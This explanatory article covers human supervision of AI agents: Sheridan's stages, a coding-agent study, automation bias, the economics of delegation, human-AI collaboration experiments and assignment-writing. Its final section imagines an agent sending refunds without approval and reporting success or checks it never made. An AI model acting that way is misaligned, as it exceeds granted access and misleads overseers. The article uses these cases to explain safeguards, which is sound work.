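# How people supervise and direct AI systems at work

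## What it means to supervise a machine

Supervising an AI system at work means giving it a task, following what it does, correcting it and deciding whether to accept the result. The practice has spread with AI agents, which plan their own steps toward a given goal and act through software tools with little further instruction. A person who once wrote the program, the report or the reply to a customer now gives that work to an agent and is responsible for the result. Engineers and psychologists have studied similar supervision in aircraft, power stations and chemical plants since the 1960s, and most of the vocabulary comes from their research.

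Software development has gone furthest in this direction, so the example here is an invented morning for a developer. She has three tickets, which are written requests for one change each to a program. At 9:00 she describes the first job, fixing a bug in how an online shop adds up discounts. She writes down what goes wrong, which files the agent may change and which test must pass. At 9:07 she starts the agent and turns to the second ticket, a button that exports orders to a spreadsheet. By 9:15 a second agent is working on that. She looks back at the first, sees it editing the payment code, stops it, adds a sentence to her instructions and starts it again. At 9:20 she writes instructions for the third ticket, replacing an outdated software library, and starts a third agent.

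At 9:30 the export button is ready. She reads the changed code, runs the tests, clicks the button and finds a column missing, so she types two lines telling the agent to add it. At 9:36 she discovers that the third agent has been stuck on a failed download for six minutes. At 9:45 the discount fix comes back correct apart from a misleading label. She changes the label by hand because typing the request would take longer, and it is the only word of the program she writes herself in the 50 minutes. Then she adds a line to the file of standing instructions that all three agents read, telling them to leave the payment code alone.

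She is a supervisor because she assigns the work, follows it, corrects it, and accepts or rejects the result. At 9:07 she delegates, which means she hands over a task with some discretion over how to do it. She is also a coordinator, which here means a supervisor who directs several AI systems, or a mix of people and AI systems, at the same time. The word has no settled definition, and researchers also write of operators, principals, and humans "in", "on" or "over" the loop.

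### Sheridan's five stages

Thomas Sheridan, a mechanical engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, gave the name supervisory control to work in which a person plans, instructs, monitors and intervenes while a machine executes. The term comes from the office, where a manager gives general directions and staff turn them into detailed actions and report back in summary. *Research and Modeling of Supervisory Control Behavior* (Sheridan and Hennessy, 1984) describes automated equipment as letting a person deal with a physical process in the same way. Its strict definition also requires the computer to close a control loop, which means that it acts, senses the result and acts again without waiting for the person. A coding agent that edits a file, runs a test, reads the error and edits again meets that condition. So does a much simpler system, an elevator with an operator who presses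 "door open" when a late passenger appears.

The supervisor's job runs through five stages:

1. **Plan.** Work out what the machine should do, within what limits and by what general approach.
2. **Teach.** Turn the plan into instructions that the machine can execute.
3. **Monitor.** Watch the execution for signs of trouble and make small adjustments.
4. **Intervene.** Break in to stop the task, change the instructions or take over by hand.
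5. **Learn.** Take from the experience whatever will improve the next plan.

Two loops connect the stages. The inner loop runs from intervening back to teaching, as when the developer stopped her first agent and added a sentence. The outer loop runs from intervening through learning to the next plan, and takes much longer. Sheridan and Hennessy also drew a third, very short loop within monitoring, for adjustments made without stopping the machine.

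Supervisors differ in how much they let the machine do before they have a say. In *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (1978), Sheridan and Verplank proposed a scale of ten levels of automation for remotely operated undersea vehicles. At the lowest level, the person does everything. At level five, the computer carries out its chosen action only if the person approves. At level six, it goes ahead unless the person vetoes the action, and at the top level it acts without the person. In 2000, Raja Parasuraman, Sheridan and Christopher Wickens applied the scale separately to four functions: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. Rating each function separately is useful with AI agents because a single level can't describe some arrangements, such as when a developer lets an agent search an entire codebase freely but requires her approval before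 it deletes anything.

In practice, how people supervise a machine depends largely on trust. Sheridan and Hennessy point out that operators respond to how trustworthy the machine appears, which may differ from how trustworthy it is. Operators who trust a reliable system too little spend time on unnecessary checks. Past some point they prefer to do the job themselves, which may well be quicker than supervising the system.

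### Seven stages for coding agents

Sheridan based his account on machines that carried out goals and instructions a person had specified, whereas coding agents decide much of how to do a task themselves. *The Work Behind Delegation* (Park, Arvi and colleagues, September 2026) examines how far his stages still apply to these agents. The team, based mainly at the South Korean university KAIST, recruited 20 people who regularly used agents and had at least three years of professional or research experience in software. The analysis excludes one participant who could not use their normal setup. The other 19 had between three and 26 years of experience, with a median of five.

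Each participant brought a task from a real project, such as fixing order bugs in a trading system or moving a blog to a new database. In a 90-minute video session, each answered questions for about ten minutes, worked on the task for about 40 minutes while thinking aloud, and then spent about half an hour drawing a diagram of how they supervised. The researchers built a first framework from eight sessions and tested it against each of the remaining eleven. They dropped one stage and added one loop during testing, and the final framework had seven stages.

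| Stage | What the developer does | Nearest part of Sheridan's cycle | Passages in 30 Reddit threads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan | Writes down goals, limits and success criteria, often over several drafts | Plan and the first round of Teach | 204 |
| Monitor | Reads the agent's reasoning, commands and file changes during the run | Monitor | 73 |
| Wait | Leaves the agent running and turns to something else | None | 74 |
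| Review | Inspects and tests the finished work | Part of Monitor | 366 |
| Teach | Sends corrections after the review | Teach, for corrections only | 127 |
| Manual fix | Corrects the work by hand | Part of Intervene | 40 |
| Update assets | Records lessons in files that guide later runs | Learn | 230 |

The first round of teaching happens during planning, because an agent can act directly on a plan written in ordinary language. One backend developer told the researchers that "the planning itself was the teaching". Developers revise the plan several times before any work starts, often asking an AI system to criticise the draft.

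Sheridan's cycle does not include waiting, which participants firmly distinguished from monitoring. While the agent ran, one participant planned the next assignment and another sometimes watched YouTube. Many alternated between monitoring and waiting. They read the agent's output for a while, left, and stopped the run if something looked badly wrong when they returned.

Review becomes a separate stage, whereas Sheridan had treated assessment as part of monitoring. This is probably because a change to a program can be examined before anyone accepts it, while the operator of a chemical plant has no finished product to examine before the consequences occur. Review also reveals gaps in the plan, since an agent guesses at whatever the plan left out. The developer can then send the agent new instructions, which leads back to monitoring or waiting, or she can fix the work herself and review it again.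 She keeps the lessons in project documents and instruction files as well as in her memory.

Park and colleagues used Reddit posts to study how developers distribute the effort of supervising an agent. They started with 41,757 posts from three programming forums, dated 17 May to 17 August 2026, and used a language model and their own reading to narrow these to 102 threads containing 12,912 comments. Three demands recurred: developers had to keep the agent to what they meant, make sure the code was good and didn't merely work, and keep understanding a program that the agent was writing. They had three strategies for coping with these demands.

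The first approach is to put the effort into planning. Developers listed what the agent must and must not do, named the files it could touch, and wrote down in advance what would count as finished. Some had one model draft the plan and a competitor's model criticise it until the two agreed. They hoped the agent would then work for longer with fewer corrections, and one developer reported uninterrupted runs of several days.

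Other developers automated part of the supervision. Some used agents to detect when another agent was stuck, or had models from several companies review one another's code. Some used hooks, which are small scripts that run automatically at a fixed point, such as a test that runs after every edit. They still made small fixes by hand because it was quicker, and one developer periodically rewrote a risky function without the agent "just to keep the map in my head".

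The third strategy is to turn repeated instructions into something permanent. One developer got tired of writing the same review comment and built an automatic check for it. Another kept a file in which the agent had to record each of its mistakes. A third had the agent end each session by writing a note on the state of the work, so that the developer could resume it later. These checks and files reduce repetition, but somebody has to write them and keep them current.

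This is the best available description of the job, but it offers much less evidence about whether the job is done well. Park and colleagues did not measure whether heavier planning reduces later correction or whether review by agents improves code, and they list both as future work. Participants drew their diagrams after the researchers had shown them Sheridan's framework, which may have shaped the result. The Reddit sample leans towards enthusiasts, with 70 of the 102 threads from a forum devoted to one product, Claude Code, and only six from a general forum for experienced developers. The counts in the table show what people write about, which may not match how they spend their time.

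Even so, the small number for monitoring deserves attention, because Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026) reach a similar picture by philosophical argument in *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*. They imagine an agent that handles dozens of items of a research leader's correspondence an hour. If she approves every message, she loses the benefit of delegating, but if she looks only at overall patterns, she may learn of a harm only after it has built up. They conclude that supervision moves mainly to planning and teaching before the run and to learning after it. They also explain that planning for an agent takes more work than briefing a colleague because the supervisor has to write down the organisation's purposes, which a colleague has absorbed through training and years of conversation. A colleague can also say whether he sees why something matters.

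### Bainbridge's ironies

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, argued that automation can make the human part of a job harder. She wrote about process plants and flight decks. Her argument starts with a designer who regards the operator as unreliable and tries to remove him. The designer automates whatever he knows how to automate and leaves the rest to the operator, whether or not those tasks suit a person or fit together.

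After a process is automated, the operator usually still has to watch the system and take over when it fails. Taking over requires skill, and skill fades without use. Bainbridge describes how an experienced operator brings a process to a new level smoothly, with few actions, while a novice makes it swing above and below the target. An expert who has only watched for a long time may perform like the novice. He also takes over when something has already gone wrong, which requires more skill than usual. Knowledge of the plant fades too, because people easily recall only what they use often. The first supervisors of an automated plant draw on what they learned when they ran it by hand, and Bainbridge reports a concern that later generations will lack that experience.

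Monitoring a machine is harder than it looks. Citing Norman Mackworth's vigilance studies of 1950, Bainbridge says that even a highly motivated person cannot keep up effective visual attention for more than about half an hour when very little happens. An alarm can do the watching instead, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm breaks. Her more serious objection is that the operator has been given "an impossible task". The company installed the computer because it decides better or faster than he does, and now asks him to confirm that it is deciding correctly. He cannot follow its decisions in real time, so he can only judge whether they look acceptable, and if human judgment was inadequate for the task to begin with, he has no good basis for that either.

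Her last irony is that the most successful automation may need the greatest investment in training, because a system that hardly ever fails gives its operator no practice. Her remedies are hands-on control for a short period in each shift, practice on simulators, and automatic shutdown wherever stopping is simple and inexpensive.

The essay *AI and the ironies of automation* applies Bainbridge's argument directly to office work in which AI agents act and a person monitors them. Part of the argument is weaker in this setting because much of it depends on speed, and she grants that people without time pressure "can be impressive problem solvers". A developer can usually stop an agent without much harm and spend an hour reading its changes. This is less reassuring once the agent sends messages or moves money. Bainbridge's argument about skill does not depend on speed, and supervision comes closer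 to the impossible task she describes as agents take on work that their supervisors could not have done themselves. *The ironies of automation... still going strong at 30?* (Baxter, Rooksby and colleagues, 2012) uses case studies from three fields that rely on critical technology to identify where the ironies persist.

### Awareness, complacency and bias

Researchers have separate names for the troubles that Bainbridge describes, and people often confuse them.

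Situation awareness means perceiving what is happening, understanding what it means and foreseeing what comes next. For example, Bainbridge describes manual operators who came into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing before they had to control it.

The out-of-the-loop problem is that people who watch a process instead of doing it lose that awareness and recover more slowly from failures. Suppose an agent has spent an hour restructuring a program when the program stops working. The developer who wrote the old version would have known where to look in it, but now she has to read through an hour of the agent's changes before she can start work on the fault.

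Complacency means checking an automated system less than its error rate warrants, because the system usually works. Plant managers tried to prevent it by requiring operators to keep a log of instrument readings, but Bainbridge notes that people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

Automation bias is giving too much weight to a machine's output, either by accepting its recommendation over contrary evidence or by missing a problem because the machine did not flag it. For example, a developer might accept an agent's summary that all tests passed while the test record on her screen lists two failures, or overlook a password in plain view because the reviewing agent raised no warning. Complacency, by contrast, would have kept her from opening the test record at all. Looking more often corrects complacency but does not help someone who looks and then defers to the machine.

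### The assumption that workers become supervisors

Much writing on AI and work assumes that people whose tasks go to machines will move on to supervising them. Park and colleagues start from this assumption about programmers, writing that as developers delegate more, "their role shifts from direct implementation toward coordination and oversight". Sheridan makes a more general claim in a text from the Human Factors and Ergonomics Society (HFES). He writes that people and automatic machines do better together than either does alone, which usually means "the human acting as supervisor". He also admits that the proper human role in each setting is still difficult to understand.

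Neither statement is a forecast of who will have a job, though people easily read one into them. Supervisory work will exist because somebody has to set goals and accept results, but the people who did the old work may not get it or be good at it. Suppose three developers used to handle that morning's three tickets, and one of them now handles all three with agents. The other two will have as much supervising to do as she does only if the company finds six more tickets. Having one supervisor for many machines is efficient because it needs fewer supervisors than machines, and Sheridan and Hennessy regarded it as a proven principle of organisation.

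The interviews with 19 developers cannot settle the question, because Park and colleagues recruited people who had already moved into supervising agents. We can learn from them what the job involves, but not how many others tried it and failed, disliked it or were never offered it. All 19 also had at least three years of experience, and most probably learned to program before agents wrote many programs. On Bainbridge's account, that makes them the fortunate first generation, who supervise with skills they built up by doing the work. A newcomer who starts as a supervisor lacks those skills.

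## Dividing the work between people and AI

Before the developer writes any instructions, she has to decide which tickets an agent should get at all. A simple rule compares costs: delegate a task when instructing the system, checking its work and repairing its mistakes together cost less than doing the task by hand. As a formula, delegation pays when

*I* + *C* + *p* × *R* < *D*

where *I* is the cost of instructing, *C* the cost of checking, *p* the chance that the work contains a mistake, *R* the cost of repairing it and *D* the cost of doing the task by hand. Minutes of her time will serve as the unit.

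Suppose a fourth ticket calls for a change to how the shop calculates sales tax, which she could make herself in 40 minutes. Writing the instructions would take 8 minutes, and checking the result would take 22 because the tax rules have many exceptions. If the agent never makes a mistake, delegating takes 30 minutes of her time and saves 10. But each mistake adds an hour, because she has to find the fault in code she did not write. She breaks even when the agent gets one job in six wrong, so she should delegate if its error rate is 10% but do the job herself if it is 20%.

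People also miss mistakes when they check work. Suppose the agent makes a mistake in only 5% of jobs, she overlooks one mistake in five, and each overlooked mistake takes the company 15 hours of correcting invoices. On average, the mistakes she catches add 2.4 minutes per job and the ones she overlooks add 9, bringing the total to 41.4 minutes. This modest error rate turns the time saved into a small loss, and most of the extra time comes from the 1% of jobs in which she overlooks a mistake.

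| Assumption | Delegating (minutes) | By hand (minutes) |
|---|---|---|
| No mistakes | 30 | 40 |
| Agent wrong in 10% of jobs, every mistake caught | 36 | 40 |
| Agent wrong in 20% of jobs, every mistake caught | 42 | 40 |
| Agent wrong in 5% of jobs, one mistake in five overlooked | 41.4 | 40 |
| The same, and one in 100 of her own jobs also has a mistake that reaches customers | 41.4 | 49 |

The bottom row includes her own mistakes because people easily compare a fallible machine with a perfect person. With those mistakes counted, delegating again takes less time than doing the work herself. The result also depends on how often she can reuse the instructions and on who does the checking. If the same instructions serve ten similar tickets, they take less than a minute per ticket, and a colleague who knows tax law would check faster and overlook less.

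Published claims about savings from AI often leave out the human work involved. Margondai, Rader and colleagues (2026), in *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier*, discuss GDPval, an OpenAI test of 1,320 professional tasks from 44 occupations. People often repeat that AI models do such tasks about a hundred times faster and cheaper than experts. That figure covers only running the model, not specifying the task, checking the result and fitting it into the rest of the work.

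### When a person and an AI system share a task

A person and an AI system can also work on a task together, and people usually expect the two to do better together than either would alone. This result is called complementarity. Testing for it requires measuring how well the person does alone, how well the AI system does alone, and how well they do together. If an experiment doesn't measure the AI system alone, researchers can't tell whether adding the person helped or hurt performance.

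Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, pooled experiments that measured the performance of people alone, AI alone and the two together. They started with 5,126 papers and kept 74 published between January 2020 and June 2023, which contained 106 experiments and 370 measured effects. On average, the combination did worse than whichever of the two did better alone, by 0.23 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39), a small effect by the usual conventions. The combination beat people working alone by 0.64 standard deviations, but this figure may be too high because the team found signs that studies reporting such gains are more likely to be published.

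In decision tasks, where people chose from a fixed set of options, combining people and AI lowered performance by 0.27 standard deviations. In creation tasks, such as writing a text or making an image, it raised performance by 0.19. Only 34 effects came from creation tasks, so the gain could be due to chance, but the difference between the two kinds of task was statistically significant. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that creative work includes a lot of routine filling-in, which a person can hand over while keeping the part that needs an idea. In most of the decision experiments, by contrast, the system and the person each made the entire decision, and the person then made the final choice.

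Whether people or the system performed better alone mattered even more. When people did, the combination beat them by 0.46 standard deviations. When the system did, the combination fell 0.54 standard deviations short of it. Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with results from one team that ran the same experiment with different materials. In spotting fake hotel reviews, people were right 55% of the time, the system 73%, and the two together 69%. In identifying birds, people were right 81% of the time, the system again 73%, and the two together 90%. The likely explanation is that only people who are good at a task can tell when to ignore the machine.

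This is a problem for anyone who wants to keep a person in charge of decisions that a machine makes better. Showing the system's confidence and having it explain its recommendation are popular remedies, but neither made a significant difference. Only three experiments assigned the person and the AI separate parts of the task in advance. Their average gain was 0.22, but that estimate is far too uncertain to count as a finding.

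Margondai and colleagues point out that most of the experiments in this sample predate today's leading language models and that many used simple classifiers. Results also varied so widely between experiments that the average is a poor guide to any particular case. Accuracy is also only one measure, and a hospital might reasonably keep a doctor who lowers average accuracy if she prevents a few disastrous errors.

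### Why good advice gets lost

Newer trials with language models still show people failing to benefit from a system that outperforms them. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (2024), Ethan Goh and colleagues gave 50 American physicians up to six written patient cases to work through in an hour. One group could use GPT-4, an OpenAI language model, along with their usual reference sources, while the other had only the reference sources. The median scores for diagnostic reasoning were 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without, a difference that could easily be due to chance. GPT-4 alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the physicians without it.

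The physicians therefore gained almost nothing from access to a model that diagnosed better than they did. Part of the reason may be that they wrote their own prompts, whereas the researchers had worked on the prompt for the GPT-4-only condition. Access helped more in a second trial by the same group (2025), in which 92 physicians answered questions about how to manage a patient's care. Physicians with GPT-4 scored 6.5 percentage points higher than those without it, but spent about two minutes longer on each case. The researchers still could not detect a difference between physicians with GPT-4 and GPT-4 alone.

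In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Nikhil Agarwal, Alex Moehring, Pranav Rajpurkar and Tobias Salz (2023) had professional radiologists read chest X-rays with and without an AI system's predictions, and with and without the patient's clinical history. The history improved their readings, but the predictions did not do so consistently, and for some cases the radiologists were more accurate without them. The researchers concluded that, unless radiologists could correct their mistakes in using the predictions, most cases should go to either the radiologist or the AI system, and few to both.

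*Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2025) estimates how much weight people give to their own evidence and to the machine's. If the two are independent, each should have a weight of 1. The radiologists gave their own evidence a weight of 0.87, which is about right, but gave the machine's only 0.26. Members of the public who checked facts online gave the machine's evidence a weight of 0.8 and their own 1.6. Both groups moved too little towards the machine's assessment, but telling them to trust it more would address only the radiologists' problem, because the public's main mistake was to overweight their own evidence. The paper suggests that professionals may know their own abilities and distrust outside advice, while amateurs are open to advice but overestimate themselves. This remains a guess, because the comparison covers only two groups, who did different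 tasks.

### Sorting cases by who is more likely to be right

If people handle advice badly, a designer can stop asking them to combine it with their own judgment and give each case to whoever is more likely to get it right. The difficulty is that people change their behaviour when the arrangement changes, and nobody can test every possible arrangement. In the August 2026 version of their paper, Agarwal and colleagues offer a shortcut for tasks with two possible answers, such as deciding whether a statement is true or false. It needs only one fact about people, which is how often they are right when they see the machine's estimate. The authors call this a sufficient statistic, because once the designer knows it, nothing else about how people think affects the choice. The method has five steps:

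1. **Calibrate the machine.** Compare its past estimates with the correct answers and adjust them, so that 70% of the statements it rates as 70% likely to be true really are true.
2. **Measure the people.** Show them the estimate, *x*, for a sample of cases and record how often they answer correctly at each value. The resulting curve is *V*(*x*).
3. **Compare the two.** A machine answering alone is right with probability *x* or 1 − *x*, whichever is larger. Automate the cases where that number is higher than *V*(*x*), and give the others to people.
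4. **Decide how much of the estimate to show.** If the curve *V*(*x*) bends upward like a bowl, people should see the exact estimate. If part of it bulges the other way, they do better with a vaguer one.
5. **Predict the result.** At each value of *x*, take the accuracy of whoever gets the case, and average over how often each value occurs.

To illustrate the fourth step, suppose the machine rates two statements at 30% and 70%. The designer could show people both figures or only the average, 50%. If the curve is bowl-shaped, people's average accuracy at 30% and 70% is at least as high as their accuracy at 50%, so showing the exact figures can't lower average accuracy. The curve can bulge, however, if people stop trying when the machine's rating is confident.

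In the third step, a perfectly rational person would never do worse than the machine, because she could always copy its answer. Where the curve falls below the machine's own accuracy, people are therefore giving its estimate too little weight, and automating those cases improves accuracy.

The whole analysis assumes that people's accuracy depends only on the estimate they see, not on how the designer chose it. This assumption can fail, for example, if the statements that are easy for the machine are also easy for people. People will then do better without the machine's help than the curve predicts.

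Agarwal and colleagues tested the method on statements drawn from Wikipedia, about two thirds of them true. OpenAI's GPT-4o, without internet access, estimated the probability that each statement was true. In July 2024, 1,501 Americans recruited online judged 30 statements each. They saw GPT-4o's estimates, could search the web, and earned more for accurate answers. They were more accurate than GPT-4o when its estimate was between 33% and 69%. When the estimate was 50%, which is equivalent to guessing, they were right 62% of the time. Outside the 33% to 69% range, they would have been more accurate if they had simply followed the estimate.

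The researchers used this curve to predict how accurate five arrangements would be, then tested all five in September with 2,000 new participants. In one, called a "stoplight", the estimate people saw could take only three values, meaning likely false, uncertain and likely true.

| Arrangement | Predicted accuracy | Measured accuracy | Human seconds per statement |
|---|---|---|---|
| People decide everything, without the machine | 67.3% | 68.9% | 48 |
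| People decide everything, with its exact estimate | 73.5% | 72.3% | 45 |
| People decide everything, with a stoplight | 73.2% | 72.5% | 45 |
| Machine takes the confident cases, people get the rest without its estimate | 74.8% | 74.7% | 16 |
| Machine takes the confident cases, people get the rest with its estimate | 75.1% | 74.9% | 20 |

GPT-4o alone would have scored 73.3%, slightly more than people who had its estimate for every statement. Dividing the statements between people and GPT-4o gave a higher score than either. Showing people the estimate for the statements they kept added only 0.2 percentage points, which could be chance, so most of the benefit in this task came from deciding who got which statement.

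The delegation rule gives a way to judge whether involving people was worthwhile. For every 1,000 statements, the arrangement in which people worked without the estimate produced about 14 more correct answers than GPT-4o alone and took about four and a half hours of human time, or 19 minutes per extra correct answer. That time would be well spent in a court case, but probably not in sorting comments on a website.

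The method can also project results for newer models without recruiting more participants. GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model from mid-2026, classified 86.4% of a sample of the statements correctly when it could search the web. Based on the 2024 participants' curve, people would still handle 13.9% of the statements in the best arrangement, down from 45.5% with GPT-4o, but accuracy would be only about 0.4 percentage points higher than with Sol alone. If people saw Sol's estimate and made every decision, accuracy would fall to 83.0%. These projections assume that people would respond to Sol's estimates as they did to GPT-4o's. They probably also understate Sol's accuracy, since 12 of the 20 apparent errors the researchers examined came from wrong or ambiguous labels in the data.

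The participants were untrained and had no stake in the statements, so a company using the method would have to measure its own staff. It would also need a record of which past cases the machine got right, because a language model's stated confidence is no substitute. Margondai and colleagues cite a 2024 study in which models reported 80% to 100% confidence whether or not they were correct. A record of past cases is easier to build for fact-checking or insurance claims than for an agent that does a different job every day.

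### Mammography: letting the machine direct attention

Breast screening in Sweden provides the best evidence that routing cases can work outside an online experiment. Two radiologists normally read every mammogram. In the MASAI trial, an AI system scored each examination for cancer risk from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those with scores from 1 to 9, and two read those with a score of 10, according to AusDoc's *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows*. The system marked suspicious areas on the image for the radiologists but never cleared a woman by itself.

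*Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening* reports that about 90% of the examinations went to a single reader. That averages about 1.1 readings per examination instead of two, a 45% reduction, which is close to the 44% reduction in reading work that the trial measured.

The hardest test of the shortcut was whether it missed cancers, so researchers looked at interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a clear screening result and before the next round. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, January 2026) reports the trial's final results. The trial randomly assigned 105,934 women to AI-supported or standard screening between April 2021 and December 2022 and followed them for two years.

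Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* reports 12% fewer interval cancers with AI support than with standard screening (82 compared with 93, or 1.55 and 1.76 per 1,000 women). The difference could easily be chance (p = 0.41), so AusDoc's headline overstates the result. The trial was designed to show only that the rate with AI support was not more than 20% higher. The data were compatible with anything from 35% lower to 18% higher, so the trial narrowly met that goal.

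Screening caught 80.5% of cancers with AI support and 73.8% without, and it correctly cleared 98.5% of healthy women in both groups. Lund University reported that screening detected 29% more cancers in total in the AI-supported group. An interim analysis of the first 80,033 women, summarised in *Augmentation or erosion?*, had found similar recall rates, 2.2% with AI support and 2.0% without. It is still unclear how many of the extra cancers would ever have harmed the women, since a large rise in detection should eventually produce a clear fall in interval cancers.

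National programmes report results in the same direction. *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening* reports that in Denmark, detection rose from 7.0 to 8.2 cancers per 1,000 screens after the programme introduced AI, while false positives fell from 2.39% to 1.63%. Among 463,094 women in Germany, detection was 6.7 per 1,000 with AI and 5.7 without. Neither programme assigned women at random, so other differences may explain part of these results.

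The Swedish arrangement suits serious decisions better than the fact-checking one because a radiologist still looks at the image if the machine wrongly gives it a low score. The hospital skips the second reading where it is least likely to matter and keeps it for the tenth of examinations with the highest risk. But the trial tested the routing and the marks on the images together, so it is unclear how much each contributed. The starting point was also unusual, because few workplaces have two experts do every job independently and can do without one of them.

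### Teams of several people

Teams do much office work, and a new AI system also changes how colleagues divide that work among themselves. Fabrizio Dell'Acqua and colleagues (2025), in *The Cybernetic Teammate*, studied this with 776 professionals at the consumer goods company Procter & Gamble. In one-day workshops, participants developed new product ideas for their own business units. The researchers randomly assigned them to work alone or in pairs, with or without a GPT-4 tool. Each pair had one person from research and development and one from the commercial side.

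Evaluators then scored the proposals. Compared with people working alone without AI, pairs without AI scored 0.24 standard deviations higher on average, people alone with AI 0.37 higher, and pairs with AI 0.39 higher. One person with AI therefore did at least as well as two people without it. People working alone with AI also spent about 16% less time than those working alone without it. Pairs with AI were the most likely to produce proposals in the top tenth.

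Without AI, research staff working alone tended to propose technical solutions, and commercial staff tended to propose commercial ones. With AI, both groups' proposals balanced the two, so the tool supplied some of what a colleague from the other group would have contributed. Participants with AI also reported more enthusiasm and less frustration.

The experiment gives managers some reason to halve their teams, but only for producing a first draft of an idea in a single day. Participants didn't have to get the product through testing or persuade a factory to make it, tasks for which a colleague from research may be harder to replace. The experiment also had no group in which GPT-4 worked alone, so we can't tell from it whether the professionals and the tool were complementary in the strict sense.

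Harang Ju and Sinan Aral (2025), in *Collaborating with AI Agents*, recorded minute by minute how people and agents divide a shared job. They had 2,310 people make advertisements for a think tank, each randomly assigned to work with either another person or an AI agent. Both partners could send messages, edit the text and choose or generate images in a shared workspace. The pairs produced 11,138 advertisements.

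Working with an agent increased communication by 137%, mostly about the job. People sent 23% fewer social messages when their partner was an agent, used more of their messages to suggest content, and edited the text directly 20% less. They shifted somewhat from writing to directing, although nobody had told them to supervise.

In Ju and Aral's study of teams making advertisements, productivity per person was 60% higher in teams of one person and an AI agent than in teams of two people. Because the human-agent teams had half as many people, each produced about 80% as much as a human pair. Their text was better, but their images were worse. Ju and Aral then ran the advertisements online, where people saw them about five million times, and overall the two kinds of team performed about equally well. A sensible division would have given the agent more of the text and left the choice of images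 to a person. The teams were free to divide the work this way, but on average they did not.

### Adviser, coach or delegate

Once a company has decided to use an AI system in a task, it still has to decide whether the person or the AI acts first and which of them makes the final decision. *Choose Your Agent* (Zhu, Thain and colleagues, 2026) compared three arrangements in a bargaining game. As an adviser, the AI proposed a move, which the player could accept, change or ignore. As a coach, it commented on a move after the player had drafted it. As a delegate, it chose the move and carried it out, and the player could read its reasons but not stop it. All three used Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash.

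The 243 participants played in groups of three, trading coloured chips that were worth different amounts to each player. One player might offer seven red chips for three green ones, and the others would accept or decline. Each person played three games, one with each kind of help, and chose each turn whether to use it. The researchers scored each group by the share of the maximum joint gain it achieved. In simulations, three AI agents playing each other achieved 59.5%. In an earlier study, groups of people without AI had achieved 53.7%.

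Groups with access to the delegate gained 8.4 percentage points over the earlier groups, compared with 0.6 for the adviser and 2.6 for the coach. The delegate's gain looks significant on its own (p = 0.033), but not after the standard correction for three comparisons (p = 0.10). The paper's summary is worded more strongly than this. Although the delegate groups gained the most, 44% of participants picked the adviser and 19% the delegate when asked which kind of help they would choose for another game.

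The records of individual moves show that, with the adviser, trades that began with an AI-assisted offer created about a fifth more joint gain than trades that players proposed unaided. But players asked for its help with only 55% of their offers. When they did, they changed 29% of its suggestions, more often making the trade smaller than larger. The coach had even less influence. Only about 30% of players changed an offer after hearing its comments, and they kept their original decision to accept or decline 96% of the time. Zhu and colleagues call this a human filter, in which people turned many good proposals back into the cautious, even swaps they would have made anyway.

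This is the same loss as in the fact-checking experiment, except that some of the caution here may have been sensible. Even swaps show good faith, which people who will deal with each other again next month may need more than a slightly larger gain today, but good faith earns nothing in a game between strangers. The time limit also favoured the delegate. Players had 60 seconds for each turn and the model took about ten of them to answer, which left less time to read the adviser's suggestion or revise a move after the coach's comments.

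Zhu and colleagues propose a compromise in which the system prepares each action, waits briefly, and then carries it out unless the person objects. This resembles level six on Sheridan and Verplank's scale. It might satisfy people who want control without inviting them to rewrite everything, but much of the benefit disappears if they feel obliged to examine every action.

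## Writing the assignment, and how agents depart from it

Before an agent starts a job, the supervisor has to tell it the goal, the constraints on how it may reach that goal, what it may read, change or send, when it must stop and ask, and the test for completion. Most agents will start work even if some of these are missing, and the supervisor may not learn what they guessed until she reads the result.

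Suppose the discount bug from the developer's first ticket overcharged some of the shop's customers in March. She now gives an agent this assignment:

> Find the customers we overcharged because of the discount bug and sort it out.

A colleague would probably understand that "sort it out" doesn't include sending refunds before anyone has seen the list, but an agent with access to the payment system might start sending them at once. The corrected assignment adds six lines.

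| Part | Line she adds | Failure it should prevent |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | For each order from 3 to 17 March, work out the refund that brings the price down to the advertised one. | The agent refunds whole orders or offers vouchers. |
| Constraints | Do not change any order record or the discount code. | The agent "corrects" the old orders and wipes out the record of what customers paid. |
| Permissions | You can read a copy of the order database and write to one folder. You have no access to payments or email. | The agent sends money or apologies on the strength of an unchecked list. |
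| Points to ask | Stop and ask if an order combines two discounts, or if 30 minutes pass without progress. | The agent invents a pricing rule, or runs all night in a loop. |
| Test for completion | Put every order on one of three lists: refund due, price correct, unresolved. Together they must match the number of orders in the database. | The agent stops halfway and reports success. |
| Test for completion | Attach the database search you ran and the calculation for each refund. | The agent reports a check that it never made. |

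The permissions line is much stronger than the others if she also sets up the agent's account to match it. Without access to the payment system, the agent can't send refunds even if it ignores the sentence telling it not to. Baum and colleagues make the general point that a written assignment is only a statement of intent until something makes the agent follow it. The agent's training, limits built into its software, or limits in the computer system around it can do this. Actions that would do serious damage should be blocked by both kinds of limits as well as prohibited in the text.

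### Why the effort moves to the start

The faster an agent works, the less its supervisor can correct along the way. Baum and colleagues answer this with anticipatory oversight, in which a person sets conditions for the agent's work before it acts, then examines what it did and revises the conditions. Their example of the research leader shows why approving each action would not be enough even if she had the time. Her agent declines meetings on her behalf, each for a good reason, such as a slot that is already taken. Over a week, however, most of the refusals go to students, who tend to ask at short notice. She would probably have approved every refusal if she had reviewed them one at a time. A sentence written beforehand to give priority to the students she supervises would have helped more than these individual approvals.

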